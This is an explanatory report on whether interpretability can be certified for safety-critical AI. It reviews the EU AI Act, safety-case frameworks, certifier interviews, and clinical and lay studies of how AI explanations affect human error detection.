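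Under Article 13, "interpreting an output" can mean knowing that a score of 0.8 means a second examination is needed, without knowing how the network arrived at 0.8. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore does not oblige every provider to use a transparent model or attach a heatmap to every result.

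Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to requiring something that an experiment could measure. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. A provider could test all three with the intended users, but the Act sets no passing score.

The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions, such as applicants for credit, a right to an explanation. They can use it to understand or challenge a decision after it is made, but it does not establish beforehand that a system is safe. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) discusses this right together with similar rights in EU and British data protection law.

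Who checks compliance depends on the product. For most high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical devices go through the assessment that medical device law already requires, which must also cover Article 13. For riskier devices, this assessment involves an independent notified body.

The Act leaves aircraft and cars to their own safety legislation, but the EU must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes new rules under that legislation. Article 13 therefore does not apply directly to a network that detects runways. It affects aviation through EASA's rulemaking, which is why EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act.

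Harmonised standards are supposed to make the general wording usable. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC gave this work to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose programme includes a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee missed the Commission's original deadline.

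The delay was a main reason for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. The Commission proposed to link these dates to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. It also proposed changes to administrative burdens, but left the test in Article 13 unchanged. Without a harmonised standard, a company that sells a network for reading scans has to decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means for a radiologist and persuade a notified body that it is right.

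## How is interpretability argued in a safety case, and what do certifiers make of it?

Even where no standard defines how transparent a system must be, its maker can argue that people understand it well enough for a stated purpose. Ward and Habli, at the University of York, wrote a reusable outline for such an argument, which forms one part of a larger safety case. The outline has a series of claims rather than a score, and each claim needs its own evidence.

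The top claim is that the machine learning model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The developer has to define three of these terms. "Model" may mean one network, a component or the whole system. "Interpretable" needs a specific meaning, such as being able to explain individual decisions. "Context" covers the setting, the time and the audience. The right definitions depend on why the project needs interpretability. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the same York programme, contrasts a project that must explain accidents for legal reasons with one in which no accident is acceptable.

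### Method, context and format

The developer supports the top claim by arguing that the system's explanations use the right method and are given in the right context and format.

The argument about method has to show that the method provides the type of information promised in the top claim, and that it is faithful enough to the model. The evidence for the first part is a comparison between what the audience needs to know and what the method produces. If investigators need to explain a single accident, for example, a general description of the model is not enough. For a post-hoc explanation, faithfulness requires a technical test, because an explanation that satisfies its users may still be wrong. Ward and Habli add that even a very faithful explanation can mislead, for instance because it may not identify causes.

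The claim about an explanation's context divides into claims about time, setting and audience. A developer can support these with studies of how people do the work and checks on the finished product. The claim about setting fails if, for example, engineers can produce an explanation but doctors cannot open it in the clinic.

Finally, the audience has to be able to understand the explanation in the form they receive it. Showing that they can requires evidence from users, such as the results of a simulatability test.

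The argument should change as the product develops. Early versions use explanations to find gaps in the training data, and later versions use them to guide the design and find weaknesses in the model. Once the system is in service, the argument focuses on individual decisions.

The outline makes a vague claim easier to challenge, since a critic can accept the claim about timing but reject the one about faithfulness. But it requires only "some desired level" of faithfulness, so the developer still has to choose a measure and a threshold. Ward and Habli left presenting the outline to practitioners for future work.

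### Two networks and a tissue map

Their worked example is a system for diagnosing retinal disease that De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) described in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*. DeepMind developed it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use infrared light to build a three-dimensional image of the retina. One network produces a tissue map by labelling each part of the scan as one of 15 types, including normal anatomy, signs of disease and faults in the image. A second network uses the map to estimate the probability of each diagnosis and recommend how urgently to refer the patient.

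Ward and Habli claim transparency for the logic of the whole system, not for either network. Their argument runs as follows, with a possible test of each claim added:

| Claim | Ward and Habli's support | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Right type of information | Clinicians also identify the tissue before making a diagnosis | Ask clinicians to predict the system's diagnosis from the map |
| Faithful | The map is part of the calculation | Check that the map on the screen matches the second network's input |
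| Right time | The map comes with every diagnosis | Inspect the product in use |
| Right setting | Clinicians can see the map in the clinic | Inspect the product in use |
| Right audience | The map is for retinal clinicians | Check who uses the system |
| Right format | Clinicians already understand this way of working | Compare their decisions with and without the map |

This design gives stronger evidence of faithfulness than any heatmap could, because the second network receives only the map, so information missing from the map cannot affect the diagnosis. A clinician can compare the map with the scan, then judge whether the diagnosis fits the map. But the clinician cannot see why the first network labelled an area as fluid, or how the second network calculated the diagnosis from the map.

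The argument therefore shows that clinicians can follow the steps, but not that the networks perform them safely. The evidence for safety comes from ordinary testing. De Fauw and colleagues tried the system on 997 patients and found that about 55 of its referral recommendations (5.5%) were wrong. The two best of eight human experts had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8% using the scans alone. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral.

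Ward and Habli assumed that the system would have been just as accurate without the map. De Fauw and colleagues had already tested this by training a network to predict referrals directly from scans, and its error rate was also 5.5%. The map therefore neither lowered nor raised the accuracy of the system's recommendations, so it could improve safety only by helping clinicians notice when the system is wrong.

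### What clinicians did with the map

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, tested how an AI system's output affected clinicians' decisions. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields each diagnosed ten cases without AI help, ten with the system's diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the map. Carmichael and colleagues chose many of the cases because the system's output was wrong or ambiguous.

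The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis, which an ophthalmologist had made in person, 81% of the time without AI, 75% with the AI diagnosis and 68% with the map as well. The fall from 75% to 68% came entirely from cases that the system had got right:

| | Correct answers with AI diagnosis only | Correct answers with diagnosis and map |
|---|---|---|
| System right (210 answers) | 199 (95%) | 174 (83%) |
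| System wrong (90 answers) | 25 (28%) | 30 (33%) |
| All (300 answers) | 224 (75%) | 204 (68%) |

The slight improvement when the system was wrong was not statistically significant. Yet the optometrists reported trusting the system more when they could see the map.

One scan shows how a reasonable map can mislead. The system's diagnosis and the reference diagnosis were both normal, but the map marked small traces of a membrane on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. The people who labelled the training scans had marked every trace, including those too small to matter, so the map was accurate about the tissue but did not show what was clinically important. The map on the screen was also an average of maps from several versions of the first network, which the system runs because parts of a scan can be ambiguous. This average may differ from every map that the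 second stage receives.

It might seem that the map would do better in an ordinary clinic, where the system is rarely wrong. But if the system were right 95% of the time and the optometrists behaved as they did in the study, they would be correct in

0.95 × 0.948 + 0.05 × 0.278 = 0.91

or 91% of cases without the map, and in

0.95 × 0.829 + 0.05 × 0.333 = 0.80

or 80% of cases with it. A better defence of the map is that ordinary scans are less ambiguous, so clinicians would have fewer misleading details to act on.

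The study is weak evidence that the map does harm, because each way of presenting the cases used a different set of ten scans. Carmichael and colleagues matched the sets for diagnosis and difficulty, but individual scans still differ, and two of them account for 16 of the 25 correct answers that the optometrists lost on cases the system got right. Some specialists might also dispute the reference diagnosis for these two scans. The result still casts doubt on Ward and Habli's inference that the map would help clinicians because its format resembles the way they work, and an assessor would now have good reason to ask for a trial.

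### An adviser for air traffic controllers

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study on an online assurance platform, outlines an argument for a system not yet in service. The agent comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which manages en route air traffic over the UK. It learned by trial and error in a simulator to recommend turns and changes of altitude. In an imagined trial over London, a human controller would supervise the agent and decide whether to pass each recommendation to the pilot.

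The top claim is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers to supervise it, engineers to develop it and aviation authorities to evaluate it. The case study suggests four ways to support this claim.

Engineers could analyse the rewards used to train the agent, which were for keeping aircraft apart, keeping them on course, and avoiding excessive or constantly changing instructions. They could vary the weight of each reward to learn, for example, why the agent tends to make sharp turns. This would explain the agent's general habits better than it would explain a particular recommendation, and it might miss a rare danger that the rewards didn't account for.

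They could also measure controllers' workload and response times in simulations, with and without explanations. Controllers have only seconds to decide, and reading an explanation takes attention away from the traffic. These simulations are the most direct test of Ward and Habli's claims about timing and format. They would be more informative if the researchers also counted how many bad recommendations the controllers rejected.

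The other two suggestions are to monitor the agent for unfamiliar situations and low confidence, and to set clear rules for who can stop the trial and who investigates problems. Both would help limit harm when an explanation is missing or wrong, so they support the claim that the trial is safe more than the claim that the agent is explainable.

The case study gives no results for any of the four. It lists the explanation methods as "under investigation", although the agent's network has only about 8,320 weights. The scenario assumes that the agent has passed an assessment based on the training of human controllers, but elsewhere the case study reports this assessment's use only on agents built from rules or optimisation, and leaves open whether the learning agent should take it too.

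Some of the proposed explanations would be easy to check. For example, the explanation for a left turn might be that the agent would not have recommended it if another aircraft had been five nautical miles further away. Since the agent's weights are fixed during the trial, an engineer can move that aircraft in a simulation and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Explanations in NHS safety cases

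In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes adding explanations to documents that health software in England already needs. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the software, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but neither defines how to document an AI model's interpretability. Gigiu adds evidence from explanations at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks and monitoring the model in use.

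The example is an imaginary system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers apply the SHAP method across many patients and find that the model relies too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. They record this as a hazard because the model could miss unusual cases. They then add training data, retrain the model and find that the features are better balanced. Explanations of individual predictions now match what doctors expect, and the developers add them to the safety case.

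The first half of this example uses an explanation sensibly, to identify a specific hazard that someone can test. The second half is weaker because more plausible attributions don't show that the model misses fewer patients, and SHAP did close to chance in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on predicting a model's behaviour. The developers should count how many unusual sepsis cases the model misses before and after retraining.

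Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the argument in a safety case as the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Gigiu specifies which explanations go into which document, but says much less about why an explanation should increase confidence that patients are safe. Gigiu does advise using explanations to corroborate other tests, and states that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service.

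Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has gone further towards a practical test. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes trials of several products, including OncoFlow, which extracts facts from cancer patients' records and matches them to treatment guidelines. The developers used 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from a London hospital trust, and the best version extracted the relevant facts with up to 90% accuracy. The developers also tried SHAP and LIME, asked the model to set out its reasoning, and had clinicians review the outputs.

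The project set out to verify explainability with predefined metrics, but the report gives scores only for accuracy and related performance measures. Its evidence on explanations comes mainly from a survey of 16 clinicians. Twelve said it was extremely important to understand the AI's reasoning. Seven wanted a full breakdown of the data and logic, six wanted step-by-step reasoning and three were satisfied with a brief summary. These answers can help in choosing a format, but they do not show that any format helps clinicians catch mistakes. In another project in the same programme, MHRA found no definite threshold for how much explanation clinicians need before they trust a system.

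### Fifteen experts on certification

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods and certification for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. They recruited people from their own networks whose projects or publications concerned at least one of the two subjects. They held 17 interviews between January and March 2024 and excluded two for lack of expertise. All the participants came from, or lived permanently in, Germany, Austria or Switzerland.

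The interviews were online and followed a common guide, with room for other remarks. Participants described how they used AI and explanation methods, then discussed whether anyone could measure explainability well enough to certify it. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes. Fresz and colleagues rated each participant's expertise from 0 to 4. Six had the top rating for certification and five for explanation methods, but only one had it for both.

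Almost all participants agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured and never will be, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. They also wanted clear certification requirements, such as specific metrics, because companies otherwise cannot tell whether they comply with the AI Act. These two views are hard to reconcile unless the metrics come from user studies or measure something other than explainability, such as accuracy or uncertainty.

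They disagreed about whether explanations belong in certification. Some expected them to have little influence, because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can never be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help find them. They still regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence beside testing and formal verification.

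Most participants were in the second group. In Fresz and colleagues' summaries of the individual interviews, 12 of the 15 saw explanations as a helpful asset, although some attached conditions. Expectations were modest all the same:

| Expected impact on certification | Participants |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |
| High | 0 |

The most optimistic participant cited the theoretical guarantees of explanation methods, especially integrated gradients. One of those guarantees is completeness, but Bilodeau and colleagues had shown in 2022 that completeness does not make attributions a reliable guide to a model's behaviour.

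Much of the participants' caution came from their experience with real projects. In some, explanations had exposed errors in image models and bias in a text model. Other projects failed because users could not understand the explanations, experts had no time to study them, or nobody knew enough to check the patterns they revealed. Many participants also doubted that explanations build trust among users, who would have to trust a second system they did not understand.

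### Conforming evidence and correct evidence

Two of the participants with the most experience of certification said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard, but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. Certifiers assume that the documents describe the real product and how it was built.

With conventional evidence, that assumption fails mainly when someone makes a mistake or lies, but an explanation method can produce false evidence even when everyone follows the procedure honestly. If a standard required a heatmap for each type of pedestrian, a manufacturer could comply by submitting a complete set from a method that fails the randomisation test. Fresz and colleagues see two possible remedies. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which they can hardly do with current methods, or certifiers could examine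 how the explanations were produced, which would require much more expertise in AI.

Not every authority fits this description. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, expects an independent team to examine the finished system. An authority that already works this way could recompute the explanations itself, while one that reviews only documents would have to change its methods to do so.

Another participant pointed out that AI undermines two assumptions behind conventional software testing. Testers assume that the result for one input holds for similar inputs, and that a competent programmer does not write software that fails in completely unpredictable ways. With a neural network, it is hard to tell which inputs count as similar, and no programmer wrote the rules for its decisions. An explanation could help testers guess which inputs the network treats alike, but they would have to confirm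 the guess.

### How far the interviews generalise

Fresz and colleagues argue that more interviews with similar experts would add little, because the main opinions had converged. But people from the same professional networks may well share opinions, and the sample is too small and regional to estimate how common a view is among certifiers elsewhere. Some participants knew much more about explanation methods than about certification. The study does not report where participants worked, in order to protect their identities, so readers cannot tell which views came from people who approve products and which came from researchers. The interviews also predate most of the work on standards for the AI Act.

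Later studies have mostly surveyed other groups. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to find out what legal experts expect from explanations under European data protection law, with a credit decision as the example. The explanation a lawyer needs to challenge a refused loan may differ greatly from the one an engineer needs to approve a braking system.

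In March 2025, the British regulator MHRA held a workshop on medical AI with regulators, clinicians, developers and academics. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, reports that participants shared several of the earlier experts' doubts. They noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining, and that too much explanation can reduce users' confidence. They recommended separate criteria for different groups of users, and some suggested a standard template for written explanations. The AI Airlock programme continued with seven more products until March 2026, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

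*Explainable AI* goes further, proposing that certification move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". It argues that performance tests alone leave failure modes and biases poorly understood. This is a researchers' proposal and isn't evidence of what certifiers accept.

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reports that the certification body TÜV Austria, working with Johannes Kepler University Linz, describes machine learning systems as white boxes that people can analyse in detail, rather than as black boxes. Their scheme starts with low-risk applications and focuses on technical quality and cybersecurity. Only a summary of the requirements is public, so outside auditors cannot use the full list to certify a model.

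## Does a safe system have to be interpretable?

Most of the certification experts whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed valued explanations for finding defects. Some researchers go further and argue that nobody can justify calling a system safe without understanding it. Others reply that people have always trusted well-tested things they cannot explain, and that explanations may even make users less careful.

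### The case for understanding

In *Explainability First!*, Borg (2019) considers what a safety assessor needs when the trace from a car's safety requirements ends in a deep network. He asks whether engineers should continue the trace to the network's architecture, its weights or even particular training examples. He concludes that nobody will certify such systems until engineers can explain why they are safe.

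That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it concerns the whole system. If a separate radar stopped the car for any large object ahead, whatever the camera network outputs, engineers could explain why the car is unlikely to hit a pedestrian without knowing how the network recognises one. Borg's argument supports requiring interpretability only with the added premise that no other part of the system can keep the network's mistakes from causing harm.

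Another argument for interpretability is that a network can give right answers for the wrong reasons. Test images usually come from the same hospitals or roads as the training images, so both contain the same accidental patterns. A network that relies on such a pattern will pass the test, then fail when the pattern changes. Someone who can see what the network relies on may notice the problem before it fails.

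Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a neural network had predicted pneumonia deaths most accurately. Another model, made of readable rules and trained on the same data, contained a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers did not use the neural network on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could read.

A less dramatic case lets us follow the numbers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, trained a linear model to predict the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side:

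price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a fault in a model of apartment prices by reading its weights. The model accounts for 82% of the variation in prices, but it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, so it overvalues small apartments with too many of them. It predicts $1,516,000 for a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet with three bathrooms, and $816,000 for the same apartment with one. One-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms are very rare, so measuring accuracy on ordinary apartments would not reveal the fault. The researchers point out that finding it in a black box would have required detailed debugging.

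Testing can expose misleading cues too. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* mentions an AI system for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on the drainage tubes doctors insert to treat them. Patients with a tube already have a diagnosis, so such a system may do worst on undiagnosed patients, who need it most. A tester could discover this without an explanation by comparing the system's accuracy on collapsed lungs with and without tubes. But the tester would need to suspect the tubes, and a heatmap highlighting them could prompt that suspicion.

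### Structural inspection and accident investigation

*Explainable AI* compares explanation to structural inspection, which shows why a structure stands as well as whether it has stood so far. It argues that a model that has learned the physical mechanism behind an outcome is more likely to be right in new conditions than one that has learned a coincidence. If engineers can tell which a model has learned, they can predict its behaviour beyond the conditions they tested. This would be most useful for rare events such as mechanical failures, which are scarce in training data.

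One weakness of the analogy is that engineers have no theory for estimating a failure rate from a heatmap, whereas an inspector who finds a crack in a beam can use mechanics to estimate how much load the beam will still bear. Bilodeau and colleagues found that popular attribution methods were often no better than chance at predicting the effect of even a small change in the input. Inspecting the apartment model worked because its weights are the calculation, which brings the argument close to Rudin's preference for models that need no separate explanation.

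*Explainable AI* also argues from accident investigations. When an aircraft fails, investigators can usually trace the steps that led to the failure, then use what they learn to assign liability and prevent a repeat. Rerunning a network on its recorded inputs can do part of this. It might show, for example, that the network missed a pedestrian because of glare from a wet road, but not which other conditions cause the same miss. An account of the network's internal mechanism might identify those conditions as well.

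*Explainable AI* concedes that a model that never failed would not need to be understood, but calls the idea of such a model utopian. Interpretability is then one response to the imperfection of models, and opponents of an interpretability requirement think some other responses are better.

### Trusting what works

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine does not require its own treatments to be understood in the way some people want AI to be. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a settled account of why it works. Trials justified the use of both drugs. Medical theories of how treatments work have often been wrong, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a good result. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear,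 and that people who ask for it usually want something else, such as justified confidence or freedom from bias, which they can often get by other means.

Breast screening provides an example of such evidence from outcomes. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software assigned low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast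 cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that the rate of interval cancers with AI must be no more than 20% higher than without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial narrowly met this condition. The interval allows for an 18% increase as well as the 12% reduction that ecancer reports. The trial gives good evidence that AI support was not much worse on this outcome and that it helped radiologists find more cancers at screening (p = 0.031 for sensitivity). AI support also reduced their reading workload by 44%.

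This evidence has much of what certifiers look for in a measured property, and far more of it than any interpretability score has. An interval cancer is clearly defined, the researchers fixed the threshold beforehand, and a missed cancer is obviously connected to harm. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this connection is incomplete, because the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

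The trial was not a pure test of a black box, however, because a radiologist can inspect each area that the software marks. Sánchez suggests that AI may help most in tasks where its output is this easy to check. Both the marks and the sorting of mammograms were part of the intervention, so nobody can tell from the result how much the marks contributed. The trial does show that a health service can justify using a network without an explanation of how it computes its scores.

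### False comfort

Some researchers also object that post-hoc explanations can do harm. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current methods offer a false hope of explaining individual decisions to doctors and patients, and recommended rigorous validation instead. Babic and colleagues warned the same year that such explanations offer only the appearance of understanding, and urged regulators to focus on safety, effectiveness and clinical trials.

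The objection depends on explanations being often unfaithful and on people finding them persuasive anyway. Adebayo, Bilodeau and their colleagues supplied evidence that explanations are often unfaithful. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the possibility that a convincing explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust in the system. Only experiments on people can show how often this happens.

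Doctors who follow AI too readily can do a lot of damage even when the AI gives no explanations. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 45.5%, compared with about 80% when it was right. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary clinics. They do show how useful a safeguard against wrong advice would be.

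### What a trial leaves untested

Those who want interpretability can fairly reply that the mammography trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. ecancer lists several limits: one country, one type of mammography device, one AI system, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Hospitals also update their software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. In the trial, only mammograms with that score went to two radiologists, so an update changes which mammograms two radiologists read. The change may well be an improvement, but the trial did not test it.

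Hundreds of American hospitals were using a commercial model for predicting sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to Sánchez. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had not recognised this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. Explanations of the alerts would have had the same limitation, since each would have covered only one patient. The researchers found the problem by counting outcomes across thousands of patients, which is a point in favour of evidence from outcomes, provided that somebody keeps collecting it.

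For some hazards, trials are impossible. Aviation's threshold for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. If we treat each hour as a trial, the formula for failure-free testing gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.000000001) ≈ 3 billion hours

for 95% confidence. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years. The mammography trial could answer its question because 175 interval cancers occurred among the women who took part. No authority would let anyone collect 175 crashes.

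Knowledge of how the system works has to fill that gap. For conventional systems it does, because engineers can rely on physics, simple designs and independent backups. Present methods for interpreting networks may not be able to fill it, since nobody knows how to turn a set of heatmaps into a claim that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours. A formal proof or a simple backup system can support such a claim more directly, even when the network is poorly understood.

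### Visible models and unusual apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their apartment model to test whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. They recruited 3,800 lay people online for four experiments. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. All of them saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

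People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so the model did well on a simulatability test. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw the weights usually did worse, staying closer to the model's inflated price.

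The size of this effect follows from the published test statistics. If t is the statistic for the difference and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, the difference in standard deviations is

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For the second experiment, this is 4.16 × √(1/300 + 1/298) = 0.34. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the price when they saw the weights |
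|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: prices scaled down to US levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: people gave their own estimate first | 802 | 0.01 |
| 4: no warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4: warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 |

Effects of 0.2 to 0.4 are small to moderate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people thought about each apartment before they saw the model. It also disappeared in the fourth, when people saw a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The evidence that the warning helped is less clear for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The effect there fell from 0.35 to 0.16, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

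EASA already asks for a monitor that flags inputs outside the design domain. Such a monitor would give users the kind of warning that worked here without requiring them to understand the model.

The participants were not experts, the model was linear and nobody's safety was at stake, so we cannot assume that pilots or doctors would behave in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the visible weights to find where the model fails, but their participants, who saw the same weights, were slower to notice a failure in front of them. The researchers could take their time searching the whole model for faults, while the participants had to price one apartment after another.

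### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested the same hope on medical images with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. MDedge reports that they worked in 13 American states and that 226 received explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not. According to Physician's Weekly, each participant first saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

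The explanations were heatmaps over chest X-rays. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted areas well outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the model's advice.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanatory heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

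The benefit of heatmaps with the standard model is also uncertain. Suppose that every clinician judged three possible diagnoses for each of the three cases, and that all these judgements were independent. There would be about 2,000 judgements in each group, and the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about

√(0.77 × 0.23 × (1/2,034 + 1/2,079)) = 0.013

or 1.3 points. The observed difference was 1.5 points, which could easily be chance, and judgements by the same clinician are not really independent.

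The study used written cases instead of real patients, one style of heatmap, and biases the researchers had built in, and it did not train participants to read the heatmaps. A better explanation, such as a sentence stating that the prediction depended on age, might have worked. Even so, the study is strong evidence against assuming that giving doctors a heatmap will make them a safeguard. The heatmap did reveal the misleading cue, but most of the people who saw it were not looking for one.

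### Newer trials and reviews

Explanations do help in some experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those with explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output, a gain of 4.7 points with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.3. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so if this figure is their sensitivity, specificity must have risen from

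2 × 79.1 − 90.4 = 67.8%

to 77.2%. Explanations would then have prevented false alarms without helping anyone find a missed lesion. For a screening service this is valuable, but a safety engineer would usually worry more about the lesions that everybody missed.

In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations improved performance when they asked 4,302 people online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The participants were lay people reading text, which is a very different task from a radiologist reading a scan.

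Reviews give conflicting impressions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, counts 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions and reports a positive effect in 23 of them. But many of these compared clinicians' performance before and after they received AI help. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmaps, but the AI's diagnosis may account for the whole increase, even without the heatmaps.

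*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also from 2026, reports less encouraging results. Explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured it, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The review also includes two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as a safeguard should. These counts ignore the studies' size and quality, but experiments in many fields show a similar pattern. People perform better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but the explanations add little to the advice itself, and less rigorous studies report larger gains.

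An average effect near zero can hide a change in *which* errors people make. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but much of the increase came on predictions that were wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Critics had predicted this false comfort, which an experiment reporting only accuracy would have missed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring how well people recover from the AI's errors as well as how much they trust it. It reveals predictions and explanations in separate stages to isolate the effect of each.

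### Part of safety, or a way to find faults?

Interpretability does not seem to be part of safety itself, at least for an automatic brake. Two cars that hit equally few pedestrians in every condition are equally safe for pedestrians, whether or not anyone can understand their networks. But nobody can observe the failure rate in every condition, so engineers have to search for faults before anyone is hurt. Interpreting the network is one way to search.

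An authority that took this view would ask which faults the applicant looked for, what the search found, and whether tests confirmed each suspected fault and each repair, rather than set a minimum interpretability score. It could also measure how well the search works by planting faults for engineers to find, as Jabbour and colleagues planted biases to see whether clinicians would notice them. If a team found 16 of 20 planted faults with its interpretability tools and 9 of 20 without them, that would justify including the tools in the safety case. Finding no faults in the real network would then be some evidence that it has none, at least of the kinds that were planted.

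The search would still be one source of evidence among several. Houben and colleagues observe that most safety methods for neural networks address only one kind of weakness, so a complete argument will often need a variety of them.

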